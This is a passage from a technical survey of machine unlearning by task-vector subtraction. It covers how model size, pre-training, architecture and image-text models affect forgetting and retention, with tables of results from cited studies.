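In the CLIP experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, subtraction lowered average target accuracy by 24.3 points for ViT-B/32, 33.9 for ViT-B/16 and 45.8 for ViT-L/14. Control accuracy fell by only 2.5 to 2.9 points, as the 95% rule more or less guarantees. They conclude that results improve with scale, though attributing the measured drops to model size is an inference.

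Patch size is one confound in comparing these models by size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights, but they cut a standard 224-pixel image into 49 and 196 patches, respectively. The gap between these two models makes up 9.6 of the 21.5 points between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 has about 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-B/16, but it also uses more patches (256), so the remaining 11.9 points can't be attributed to size alone.

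Initial accuracy is another. ViT-L/14 started at 64.8% and ViT-B/32 at 48.3%, so the larger model had 16.5 points more to lose. Accuracy after subtraction differed by only 5 points (19.0% against 24.0%). As a share of initial accuracy the drop still grows, from 50% to 61% to 71%, but about four fifths of the 5-point difference comes from three of the eight datasets:

| Accuracy after subtraction | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
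|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| RESISC45 | 31.7% | 19.7% |
| EuroSAT | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| SUN397 | 50.7% | 50.8% |

The larger model ended below chance on MNIST and EuroSAT, so part of the apparent benefit of size is over-forgetting.

The side effects of fine-tuning may help explain the trend. Training on a target lowered ImageNet accuracy by 15.2 points for ViT-B/32, 10.0 for ViT-B/16 and only 2.9 for ViT-L/14. The larger model's task vectors seem to disturb ImageNet less, which would leave room for a larger coefficient under the 95% rule. The gain from fine-tuning does not explain the trend. Within one model, datasets with larger gains lost more under subtraction, but across the three models the average gain shrank (41.9, 37.3 and 29.2 points) while the drop grew.

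There is also a theoretical reason to expect size to help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, derive the edit that raises the forget-set error by a fixed amount $\gamma$ at the least cost to the retain set. Suppose that $n$ weights all have the same forget gradient $g$, and that the retain-set error curves upward equally along each of them, with curvature $h$. The smallest possible rise in the retain-set error is then

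$$\frac{\gamma^2 h}{2 n g^2}$$

Doubling the number of such weights halves the damage if the added weights are as useful for forgetting as the old ones and the edit is the best possible. Huang and colleagues prove that even following the forget gradient is generally not the best edit.

Other unlearning methods show no such clear trend. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) compared several methods, but not task vectors, on image transformers with 5.5 to 88 million weights. Its main score is the same product of three factors that Tang and colleagues used, where 1 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained model's accuracies. On ImageNet images, going from 49 to 88 million weights in the Swin family raised a two-factor version of the score by 0.003 to 0.028, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, going from 27.5 to 48.8 million weights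 lowered the main score slightly for all three methods.

### Size in language models

Cai and colleagues ran plain subtraction on two sizes of Llama. The table shows each model's retain-set extraction score after subtraction, as a share of the retrained model's score.

| Share of TOFU to forget | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 62% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 10% | 15% | 17% |
| All three tasks | 28% | 34% |

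Forget-set extraction ended at almost the same level in both models, so the larger one kept more for the same amount of forgetting. But its advantage nearly disappeared on the 10% task. The 3B model had also memorised the data more thoroughly, with a retain-set extraction of 0.884 before unlearning, compared with 0.737 for the smaller model. Firmly memorised answers can survive a larger disturbance, so the advantage might come from stronger memorisation rather than a cleaner task vector.

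An appendix extends the 5% task to an 8B Llama, but covers only training-based methods and per-parameter arithmetic with the gradient formula. NPO+ combines negative preference optimisation with training on the retain set.

| 5% TOFU task | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of retain-set extraction kept, per-parameter | 42% | 57% | 89% |
| Share of retain-set extraction kept, NPO+ | 19% | 23% | 53% |
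| Forget-set extraction, per-parameter | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.164 |
| Forget-set extraction, NPO+ | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| Forget-set extraction, retrained model | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.074 |

Retention was much better at 8B than at 3B, but forgetting was worse, with forget quality falling from −0.3 to −4.5. The edit may have been weaker relative to what the model had memorised. NPO+ shows the same pattern, so the change at 8B was not specific to task vectors. Model family also matters. Per-parameter arithmetic forgot less on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 than on the 3B Llama, and it also retained less, keeping 48% of retain-set extraction.

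The largest model in the subtraction experiments described so far is Llama-2 13B, which Liu and colleagues used in their work on harmful answers. Plain subtraction removed about as little of the harmful behaviour from this model as from Llama-2 7B, but it did much less damage. Perplexity on ordinary questions rose by about a third at 13B and more than tripled at 7B.

These results cover only two models and one task, which is too little to establish a trend. Subtraction has not been tested in this literature on models with more than 13 billion weights, and the 743-billion-weight language model mentioned earlier is 57 times that size.

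### Why evidence from adding vectors may not transfer

Researchers have studied merging, which adds task vectors to combine skills, more than subtraction, and have applied it to large language models. Cai and colleagues cite MetaGPT, a merging method that relies on language models being locally linear and on their task vectors being nearly at right angles. Yu and colleagues, also working on merging, found that most fine-tuning changes are redundant in models with up to 70 billion weights.

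Even for addition, larger models do not always benefit more. Ilharco and colleagues built sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews without Yelp labels. They took a task vector from labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between two vectors from unlabelled text, one from each site. On three sizes of T5, from smallest to largest, this closed 52%, 64% and 20% of the gap to a model trained on Yelp labels. From Yelp to Amazon, it closed 48%, 79% and 57%. The gaps for the largest model were only 0.5 and 0.7 points, so its percentages mean little.

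Good results from addition would not guarantee good results from subtraction at the same size, for three reasons:

- Adding half of each of two task vectors gives the average of two fine-tuned models, both of which work. Subtraction extrapolates beyond the trained models.
- Merging usually combines different tasks, whose vectors are close to right angles. In CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues found the largest exceptions among similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and house numbers. Unlearning often has to separate neighbours of exactly this kind.
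- Redundancy helps addition but hinders removal. Suppose a model can reach an answer by three independent routes, and an edit succeeds on each with probability 0.9. Adding the ability needs only one success, which has a probability of 99.9%. Removing it needs all three, which has a probability of 73%.

If larger models store knowledge more redundantly, merging could become easier and forgetting harder as models grow. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of these experiments tests it.

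### Pre-training can matter more than size

Mozafari's label-noise experiments compare models of nearly the same size. Three of the models below share one architecture, ViT-B/16, but were pre-trained differently. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to 40% random wrong labels came back after subtraction.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 87% | 61% |
| ViT-B/16, DINOv3 | 81% | 59% |
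| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 42% | 27% |
| ResNet-18, random starting weights | 21% | 15% |

Changing only the pre-training roughly doubled the recovery. ResNet-18 also differs in size and architecture, so its low figures can't be attributed to pre-training alone.

The models rank in the same order on backdoor removal. Mozafari scores each edited model by multiplying its accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. Over six CIFAR settings, the average score was 4.2 points below a cleanly trained model's for CLIP, 11.0 below for the ImageNet transformer and 16.7 below for ResNet-18. The attack's success rate fell below 3% in every setting for the ImageNet transformer and ResNet-18, so their shortfall was almost entirely lost accuracy. Better pre-training mainly helped the models keep their accuracy.

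Pre-training can also change how much there is to remove. Zhao and colleagues measured how well models retrained without the forgotten images classify them. On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained transformers classified 86–94% of these images correctly, and ResNet-18 only 50–63%. The researchers attribute this gap to pre-training. The gap largely disappeared on CIFAR-100, which is harder.

This complicates any comparison between released language models, because a larger model usually learns more from its pre-training data and may have had more of it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on identical data, with saved checkpoints. They could then compare a small model late in training with a large one that predicts text equally well. Nobody appears to have run subtraction on such a series.

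### Differences in architecture

Several design features could affect subtraction, and the evidence on them varies a great deal.

| Feature | Possible effect on subtraction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | The edited statistics describe no real data | Damage reported, without figures |
| Convolution or attention | Knowledge may be more or less spread out | Measured, but mostly for other methods |
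| Output vocabulary | All facts share the output weights | Inferred |
| Low-rank adapter | The edit reaches few directions | Follows from the algebra; measured for toxicity |
| Mixture of experts | The edit can change which expert runs | Untested |

#### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale an internal signal $x$ to

$$a\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+b$$

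The network learns $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent, like its other weights. But $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are running averages of the signal's mean and variance, which the network records during training and then uses to make predictions. Fine-tuning on the forget set replaces them with averages for that set. If the variance goes from 1.0 to 2.5, the task vector's entry for it is 1.5, and subtracting that from the original 1.0 gives −0.5, which is impossible for a variance. Smaller changes keep the variance positive but still produce statistics that were not measured on any dataset.

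Mozafari therefore leaves all four quantities out of the task vector and keeps the unedited model's values. Including them severely degraded performance. Leaving them out only partly solves the problem, because the old averages describe signals from the old weights. Someone with retained images could run them through the edited network and record new averages, but this method assumes no clean data.

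Transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each input. It stores no running averages to subtract, so this problem should not arise in language models.

#### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels or features. Attention in a standard vision transformer (ViT) can combine any two patches, while Swin transformers restrict it to local windows and gradually merge patches. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, subtraction came closer to retraining on Swin-T than on either convolutional network, but results on one easy dataset aren't enough to show that attention was the reason.

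The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues covers more designs. It uses 3,000 CIFAR-100 images as the forget set and tests each method in two versions. The first is the plain method, and the second sorts the images into three groups by how strongly the model has memorised them, then unlearns the groups in turn. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set.

| Score, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Small | Swin-Tiny |
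|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.619 | 0.670 |
| Training on the retain set, plain | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| NegGrad+, plain | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| SalUn, plain | 0.884 | 0.833 |
| Training on the retain set, sorted | 0.855 | 0.822 |
| NegGrad+, sorted | 0.931 | 0.975 |
| SalUn, sorted | 0.903 | 0.870 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not carry over to transformers, and that further training on the retain set works better for ViT while gradient-based methods work better for Swin. The second conclusion depends on the sorting, since the plain version of NegGrad+ did better on ViT. They also found that SalUn worked best with a saliency threshold of 0.1 on ViT and 0.3 on Swin and convolutional networks. They explain this difference by proposing that global attention spreads each piece of knowledge across more of the weights. If so, a rule such as sign consensus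 might need different settings for each architecture, but this is untested.

Huang and colleagues compared large ViT and Swin models under conditions that encourage interference. Each model used one small adapter for three tasks on indoor photographs: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating surface orientation. The impact score sums the relative deviations from the desired behaviour on four measures, then averages these sums over the tasks, so lower is better.

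When the methods had to forget a tenth of the training images for all tasks, all six existing ones did worse on Swin. The difference was tiny for NegGrad+ (31.2% against 30.5%) and large for OrthoGrad, which removes the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient (45.7% against 28.6%). The paper's new method did better on Swin, at 14.6% against 22.0%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that Swin's local windows tie together tasks that depend on the same spatial details, whereas global attention spreads interference more thinly. They measured the scores but did not test this explanation, and Swin-L is also the smaller model, with about 200 million weights against 300 million. They did not test task-vector subtraction. The comparison does show that how well a method limits interference on one transformer is a poor guide to how well it will do so on another.

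Image and language transformers may share some structure. Cai and colleagues found that in the attention layers of the 1B Llama, elements of the forget vector are larger in deeper layers. This resembles the CLIP results, where sign consensus removed more elements from shallow layers than from deep ones.

#### Output layers

CLIP has no trained output layer in these experiments because the class descriptions are fixed. Ilharco and colleagues chose such models so that fine-tuning would add no new weights. A new classifier head has no counterpart in the original model, so no task vector can be computed for it. In that case, they suggest editing only the shared weights, but they leave testing this to future work.

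An ordinary classifier has one row of output weights per class. An edit can make it stop predicting "horse" by changing that row, even if the rest of the network still recognises horses. A language model has one row per token instead, and every fact uses the same rows. If $h$ is the internal signal just before the output layer and $p_v$ is the predicted probability of token $v$, the gradient for that token's row is

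$$(p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Fine-tuning on "She was born in Rome" therefore raises the score of "Rome" whenever the signal resembles $h$. Subtraction lowers it in the same situations, which probably include questions about other people born in Rome.

Many smaller language models, including GPT-2, also use their output matrix to read tokens, so editing the output row for "Rome" changes how the model reads the word. Freezing this matrix, as the CLIP experiments froze the class vectors, would be an easy precaution to test. The experiments above do not compare results with and without freezing.

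#### Low-rank adapters

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by $BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. Subtracting it changes the layer's output for input $x$ by

$$-\lambda B(Ax)$$

The change depends on $x$ through only $r$ numbers and lies in the space spanned by the $r$ columns of $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, the adapter has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the matrix. It has no effect on any input at right angles to all 16 rows of $A$. This limit on what the edit can change may be why Zhang and colleagues removed toxicity more cleanly with adapters than with full fine-tuning.

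The limit can also force different kinds of knowledge to share directions. Huang and colleagues had the three vision tasks share a single adapter with $r = 16$ to reflect how real multi-task models share weights, and they note that this makes unlearning particularly challenging. Their method encourages each task to use its own part of the 16-dimensional space, and without that step the impact score on ViT-L rose from 22.0% to 30.8%. Sixteen dimensions are enough to give three tasks five each without overlap, but too few to give each of 200 TOFU authors even one, so a single small adapter is unlikely to keep the authors apart in this way.

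The low-rank product $BA$ usually changes every element of the matrix, so low rank does not imply sparsity. Sign consensus cannot work on $A$ and $B$ separately, because reversing the signs of both leaves their product unchanged. Researchers would have to multiply the factors first and compare the products. Averaging 30 adapters of rank 16 could then give an update of rank up to 480, and masking individual elements could raise the rank further, so the merged edit would lose the low rank that made adapters attractive.

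A developer who trains a separate adapter on data that may later need removal can delete that adapter. Huang and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared model may still contain the information, and that many separate adapters become burdensome to maintain.

#### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each such layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Many of the largest current language models use this design. If $T(x)$ is the set of experts with the highest router scores for input $x$, the output is

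$$\sum_{e \in T(x)} p_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

where $E_e$ is an expert and $p_e$ its weight in the mixture. A small edit normally has a small effect, but here it can change $T(x)$. Suppose a router sends each token to one expert, and for some token it scores expert A at 2.00 and expert B at 1.95. If subtraction lowers A's score by 0.10, the token goes to B, and the output may change abruptly. Freezing the router would not prevent this, because edits to earlier layers still change its input.

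Routing could also make a task vector look misleadingly sparse. An expert that receives no forget-set tokens gets no gradient from the forget-set error, so its part of the vector may be zero. That expert could still contain the unwanted knowledge and produce it when a differently worded question reaches it. If several fine-tuned copies route tokens differently, sign consensus would discard elements that changed in only some of them.

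All of this follows from the design. The subtraction experiments above could not test it because they used dense models, which have no router. A first test could count how often retained tokens go to different experts after subtraction, then force the original routing and measure how much of the damage disappears.

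## Models that read images and write text

A generative vision-language model passes an image $I$ through its encoder $V$ and a connector $C$, such as a projector, before the language model $L$ answers the question $q$:

$$\text{answer} = L\big(C(V(I)),\,q\big)$$

When a question has no image, only $L$ runs. Fine-tuning on text alone therefore produces a task vector that is zero in the encoder and connector, while fine-tuning on image questions can change all three parts.

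*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three very different connector designs. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network, and InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 vectors. IDEFICS inserts extra attention layers throughout the language model, which leaves no clear boundary between the connector and the language model where an edit could stop.

### A face and the text about it

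MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of fictional people with portraits, includes an architect called Anika Graves. For a model to name her profession from her portrait, the encoder has to distinguish her face, the connector or the language model has to link the face to her identity, and the language model has to produce "architect". Objects work in much the same way. The encoder represents what a horse looks like, and the language model stores what horses eat. Training on image questions may also link the face directly to "architect", without going through the facts the model associates with her name.

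*Where Identity Lives* (2026) looks for the pathways that carry identity information in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The experiment keeps the question fixed but swaps the portrait or the name, which disrupts the model's answer. It then restores one component's original activity and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. This separates a visual pathway for identity from a textual one.

A removal request might concern only one of these pathways. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, argue that unlearning should erase what the model knows about a person's appearance and keep what it knows about them from text. The table shows that case and its reverse.

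| | Forget the face, keep the text | Forget the text, keep the face |
|---|---|---|
| Should fail | "What does this person do?" with her portrait | "What does Anika Graves do?" |
| Should still work | The same question with her name, and other people's portraits | Naming her from her portrait |
| Where the task vector should act | Encoder, connector, or the layers that link faces to identities | The language model's knowledge about her |
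| Data for the task vector | Her portraits | Text about her |

In the first case, the result depends on the starting model. If it has no information about Anika Graves, fine-tuning on her portrait and profession will also train the language model on the fact that she is an architect, and subtraction will remove that fact too. If it already contains the text facts about her, fine-tuning will mostly add her face. Freezing the language model during fine-tuning also guarantees that subtraction leaves text-only answers unchanged, because they never pass through the encoder or connector. Subtraction may still impair recognition of other faces, which use the same encoder.

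In the reverse case, a text-only vector leaves the encoder and connector unchanged, and the shortcut can survive. Suppose the model answers "architect" whenever the evidence for it exceeds 2. Her name contributes 4, and her portrait contributes the same 4 through her identity plus 3 through the shortcut. Removing what the model knows under her name reduces the evidence to 0 for the text question but only to 3 for the portrait question, so the model still answers "architect" when shown the portrait. If the request covers her profession however someone asks for it, the edit has to weaken both routes.

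### A direct test on a robot

Nobody appears to have published a test of task-vector subtraction on a model that reads images and writes text. The usual comparisons on MLLMU-Bench and on *CLEAR* (2024), which adds faces to TOFU's invented authors, cover gradient ascent, its variants and negative preference optimisation. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that merging methods built on task vectors balance forgetting and retention poorly, because these two goals conflict more than the tasks people usually merge.

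The closest direct test is on a model that reads images and instructions but outputs robot movements. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a small model of this kind, whose language model has 0.5 billion weights. It had learned ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer. They followed the base-model recipe, with a separate vector for each task.

With $\lambda = 1$, the edit cut the success rate of five target tasks to 15% or less, while the tasks not targeted kept 58% of their original success on average. It failed to remove three other targets, two of which the model still completed every time. In the last two cases, the model lost the target task and nearly everything else. For the five removable tasks, Wang, Guo and colleagues then chose the smallest $\lambda$ that brought success to zero and tested the edited models from new starting positions.

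| Task removed | $\lambda$ | Successes on that task | Success kept on the other nine | Success on the worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open the drawer) | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

These figures look much worse than CLIP's, partly because the CLIP experiments select edits that limit the damage, while this one selects for complete forgetting and accepts whatever damage results. Small errors also compound over the steps of a robot task. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 100% to 99%, a 50-step task succeeds only 61% of the time. Errors would not compound this way in a one-word answer about a picture, though they might in a long description.

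The direction of the edit mattered, since a random vector of the same size reduced success on the target by only 25%. For the drawer task, subtracting only the vision-language part of the vector worked as well as subtracting all of it, while subtracting only the part that controls movement left success at 80%. The image encoder was frozen, so the experiment did not test subtracting from an encoder.

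Removing several tasks was far harder than removing one. Subtracting two vectors at reduced strength left the remaining tasks at 10%, and subtracting three or more stopped the robot from doing anything. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, removed ten ImageNet classes from CLIP one after another, and accuracy on the rest stayed fairly stable.

### Masking weights to erase a face

MMUnlearner, the method of Huo and colleagues, addresses the first of the two cases. It applies gradient ascent to portrait questions about the people to be forgotten and ordinary training to portraits of others. The ascent may change a weight only if

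$$\frac{g_{\text{t}}^2}{g_{\text{p}}^2} \ge 1$$

where $g_{\text{t}}$ is that weight's gradient on the portrait questions to be forgotten, and $g_{\text{p}}$ its gradient on everything to be preserved, including text about the same people. Cai and colleagues' Fisher formula for task vectors gives a multiplier of at least one half under exactly the same condition, so this mask is an all-or-nothing version of it. It could also be applied to a finished face vector before subtraction, though that is untested.

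The table shows accuracy in percent on MLLMU-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

| | Portraits, forget set | Text, same people | Portraits, retain set | Text, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 55.2 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
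| Gradient ascent with retain training | 54.4 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| MMUnlearner | 44.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 |

MMUnlearner removed knowledge of the faces much better than the simpler method did, and preserved text knowledge at least as well. On LLaVA, though, scores on text questions about the same people still fell 4 points, almost as much as with the simpler method.

Huo and colleagues also tried changing parts of LLaVA separately. Changing only the language model and connector lowered portrait accuracy on the forget set to 30.4%, and changing only the encoder lowered it to 33.6%. Accuracy on real-world images fell from 47.4% to 38.3% when they changed the encoder, but only to 46.5% when they changed the language model and connector. They attribute the larger drop to the encoder's mask, which they computed without any real-world images.

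In this test, changing only the encoder lowered *text* accuracy on the forgotten people from 38.4% to 33.0%, although text questions should not use the encoder. Either the evaluation supplied an image along with the text, or the score varies by about five points between runs. If the score varies that much, the 4-point loss of text accuracy on LLaVA could be noise.

### Weakening stored vectors without training

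Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Vector Weakening*, edit the weights without calculating any gradients. Their method shrinks some of the value vectors that the MLP blocks add up. It runs the forget and retain sets through the model and records the average coefficient of each value vector while the model produces its answers, $c_{\text{f}}$ for the forget set and $c_{\text{r}}$ for the retain set. The published formulas combine into one rule for each vector $v$:

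$$v \;\leftarrow\; v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\left(\frac{c_{\text{r}}}{c_{\text{f}}}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls the strength. If a vector's coefficient is 0.6 on the forget set and 0.2 on the retain set, $\gamma = 0.5$ shrinks the vector to 58% of its length. A vector stays the same if its coefficient is at least as large on the retain set as on the forget set. The method repeats this step for every batch of forget data, so the shrinking accumulates.

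Like subtraction, this method edits the weights directly, but it needs no fine-tuned copy. However, it can only shrink existing vectors, and it depends on retained data. In a test on CLEAR without the comparison to the retain set, accuracy on the people to be kept fell from 48% to 0%, while accuracy on real faces stayed at 96%. As with plain subtraction on TOFU, the edit erased the other invented people along with its targets.

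The next table gives Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on CLEAR, in percent, for the first of two test splits. Each method's settings were chosen to keep at least 95% of the original retain score.

| | 5% to forget: forget set | Retain set | 10% to forget: forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41 | 43 | 42 | 42 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 54 | 0 | 32 |
| Gradient ascent | 9 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
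| Gradient ascent with retain training | 14 | 45 | 1 | 41 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21 | 43 | 12 | 44 |
| MMUnlearner | 29 | 47 | 13 | 52 |
| Knowledge Vector Weakening | 0 | 48 | 1 | 43 |

Knowledge Vector Weakening is clearly best on the smaller request, but gradient ascent with retain training matches it on the larger one. The retain scores look noisy, since the retrained model answers fewer retained questions than the original on the 10% task. The MLLMU-Bench tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B and scored answers by their overlap with the reference answer. In four of the six settings, Knowledge Vector Weakening came closest to the retrained model or tied for closest.

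Knowledge Vector Weakening's clearest advantage is efficiency. It needs about as much memory as running the model normally, while MMUnlearner used more computation per batch than retraining. Kim, Hwang and colleagues also had trouble reproducing MMUnlearner on LLaVA. The full version scored zero on every split, and a version with low-rank adapters forgot little. The reported scores do not show whether Knowledge Vector Weakening would keep the text about a person while removing the face.

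### Moving a CLIP vector into a larger model

LLaVA-1.5 is built on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, the kind of encoder from which Ilharco and colleagues subtracted digits and traffic signs. If a developer freezes the encoder while building the larger model, its weights still match CLIP's position by position. One could then subtract a CLIP task vector inside the larger model without any further training. This would be a cheap experiment, but there are several reasons to expect trouble:

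- **The checkpoint may differ.** LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of the encoder that takes 336-pixel images, cut into 576 patches, and OpenAI trained that version for longer than the standard one with 256 patches. Other developers continue to train the encoder inside the larger model, which moves it further from CLIP.
- **The larger model reads a different output.** CLIP classifies an image with a single summary vector from the last layer. LLaVA takes the patch vectors from the layer before it, so the part of the task vector in the last layer has no effect. Nothing in CLIP's fine-tuning guarantees that the patch vectors lose the target too.
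- **The connector expects the old features.** If subtraction changes the encoder's output from $h$ to $h - \delta$, a linear connector with matrix $M$ passes on $Mh - M\delta$. The language model has never seen this shift in training and might interpret it as some other object.
- **CLIP can fail while the information survives.** Suppose an image scores 0.31 for "stop sign" and 0.30 for "yield sign". Lowering the first score by 0.02 makes CLIP wrong, but the features may still be distinctive enough for a language model to tell the signs apart. The below-chance scores on handwritten digits were a case of this.

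Choosing the coefficient is also a problem. Researchers used ImageNet accuracy to set it for CLIP, but that accuracy is a poor check on whether a model can still read a menu or count the people in a photograph.

*RAZOR* provides the nearest evidence that an encoder edit can change what a larger model writes. It applies one procedure to CLIP, to the text encoders of image generators, and to the image encoder of LLaVA-1.6. Each layer $l$ gets the score

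$$\phi(l) = \frac{\|g_{\text{f}}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2}\,\big(1-\cos(g_{\text{f}}, g_{\text{r}})\big)^{\alpha}$$

where $g_{\text{f}}$ and $g_{\text{r}}$ are the layer's forget and retain gradients and $\theta_l$ its weights. The score is high when the forget gradient is large for the size of the layer and does not point the same way as the retain gradient. RAZOR edits the highest-scoring layers first, searches for a safe step size in each, and adds further layers until the model meets its targets.

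Across ten celebrities, RAZOR reduced LLaVA's accuracy at identifying the forgotten person to 1.9% on average, compared with 2.6% for SLUG, a method that edits a single layer. RAZOR did better on seven people, worse on one and equally well on two. General performance was similar, with RAZOR scoring 60.4 and SLUG 59.8 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding. The comparison does not include the unedited model, so it does not show how much general performance either method lost.

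RAZOR computes its LLaVA edits using LLaVA itself rather than reusing edits made to CLIP. One of its loss terms is based on the full model's answers to neutral questions, a safeguard that a vector taken from CLIP alone would lack. The paper reports that the selected layers lie deeper in LLaVA than in CLIP. But LLaVA's encoder has 24 layers and the CLIP model apparently has 12, and in both models about 70% of the edits fall in the first two thirds of the layers. Relative depth might therefore be a better guide than layer number for transferring an edit.

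### Does forgetting in text carry over to images?

If forgetting in text carried over to images, the existing results on language models would be much more useful here. For facts, most of the effect is lost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B to forget 250 real people, places and works, with matching questions in text and with images. These are the accuracies, in percent, after negative preference optimisation of all the weights:

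| Material used for unlearning | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text only | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Images with text | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Unlearning from text removed 41% of the original accuracy on text questions but only 14% on image questions. Unlearning from images carried over better to text questions, though incompletely. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry with all four methods they tried and with the 32B model. One would expect this asymmetry if the model had a separate route from a person's face to the facts about that person.

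Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, found a similar failure with Covid memes and hateful memes. After they unlearned a target in the language model alone and reconnected that model to the image parts, the full system could often recover the target when given an image. Their remedy prepares the language model's starting weights, testing each practice edit on images, so that later text-only unlearning also works in the full system. For a task vector, the simplest equivalent would be to choose $\lambda$ using image questions as well as text.

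Harmful behaviour shows the opposite pattern. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained only the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B to stop giving harmful answers, using only text. The success rate of one set of image attacks fell from 75.7% to 7.5%. Balaji and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on three models. After text unlearning, fewer than 0.5% of image attacks produced an answer that a safety classifier judged harmful. After image unlearning, text attacks still succeeded 13.9% of the time on LLaVA, 9.7% on IDEFICS and 2.8% on InstructBLIP.

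Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their connectors. That is plausible, but there were only 72 text attacks, so the three rates correspond to ten, seven and two answers. The images they used to test text unlearning also contained written requests, so they were unusually close to text.

A model can learn to refuse requests whether they come as text or images, because the refusal happens in the language model. Recalling a fact about a person, however, depends on whether the model identifies that person by name or by face. A text-only task vector for toxicity is therefore more likely to work on image inputs than one for somebody's biography, though neither has been tested.

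Studies disagree about how unlearning from images affects performance on text. In *PULSE* (2025), training the connector and language model to forget cut accuracy on image questions from 78.0% to 9.6%, while accuracy on text questions fell less, from 76.8% to 35.2%. *PULSE* suggests that unlearning may mostly break the link between the image and the knowledge. By contrast, Huo and colleagues found that gradient ascent on portraits lowered LLaVA's score by 5.9 points on text about the same people and by only 2.6 points on the portraits.

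LLaVA answered fewer than half of the portrait questions before unlearning, so it may not have known enough about those people for a clear test. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) addresses this weakness with a benchmark that includes more thorough training on the facts. This training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on the benchmark's four tests from 13–27% to 81–97%. Such a model would suit a first trial of subtraction because it would clearly have knowledge to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) caution that results on invented facts taught by fine-tuning may not apply to knowledge from pre-training. They also object to comparing methods under identical training settings, which would be especially unfair to subtraction because it is so sensitive to $\lambda$.

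### Invented answers and lost image understanding

An edited model may replace the right answer with an invented one. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, LLaVA described Anika Graves from her portrait as a marine biologist. This counts as successful forgetting on the benchmark, but a user would get a false statement about a person. In similar examples from Kim, Hwang and colleagues, models edited with gradient-based methods named the wrong person, while a model edited with Knowledge Vector Weakening described only what was visible.

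A model that invents these identities does not necessarily also report objects that aren't in the image. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked this with POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in an image. With low-rank adapters, every method left the score within about half a point of the original 88.4. The score on science questions with images fell more, from 74.3 to 68.5 after gradient ascent. Training with adapters also produced less forgetting than full training, so a stronger edit might do more harm.

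The risk to image understanding depends on which part of the model is edited and on the model's design. In *PULSE*, changing only the language model lowered MMBench scores considerably, while changing the connector as well lowered them only slightly. Balaji and colleagues found that image unlearning cut IDEFICS's accuracy on everyday questions about pictures from 24% to 12% but left LLaVA and InstructBLIP almost unchanged. Huo and colleagues' encoder-only edit also caused damage, so these results give no simple rule about which part is safest to edit.

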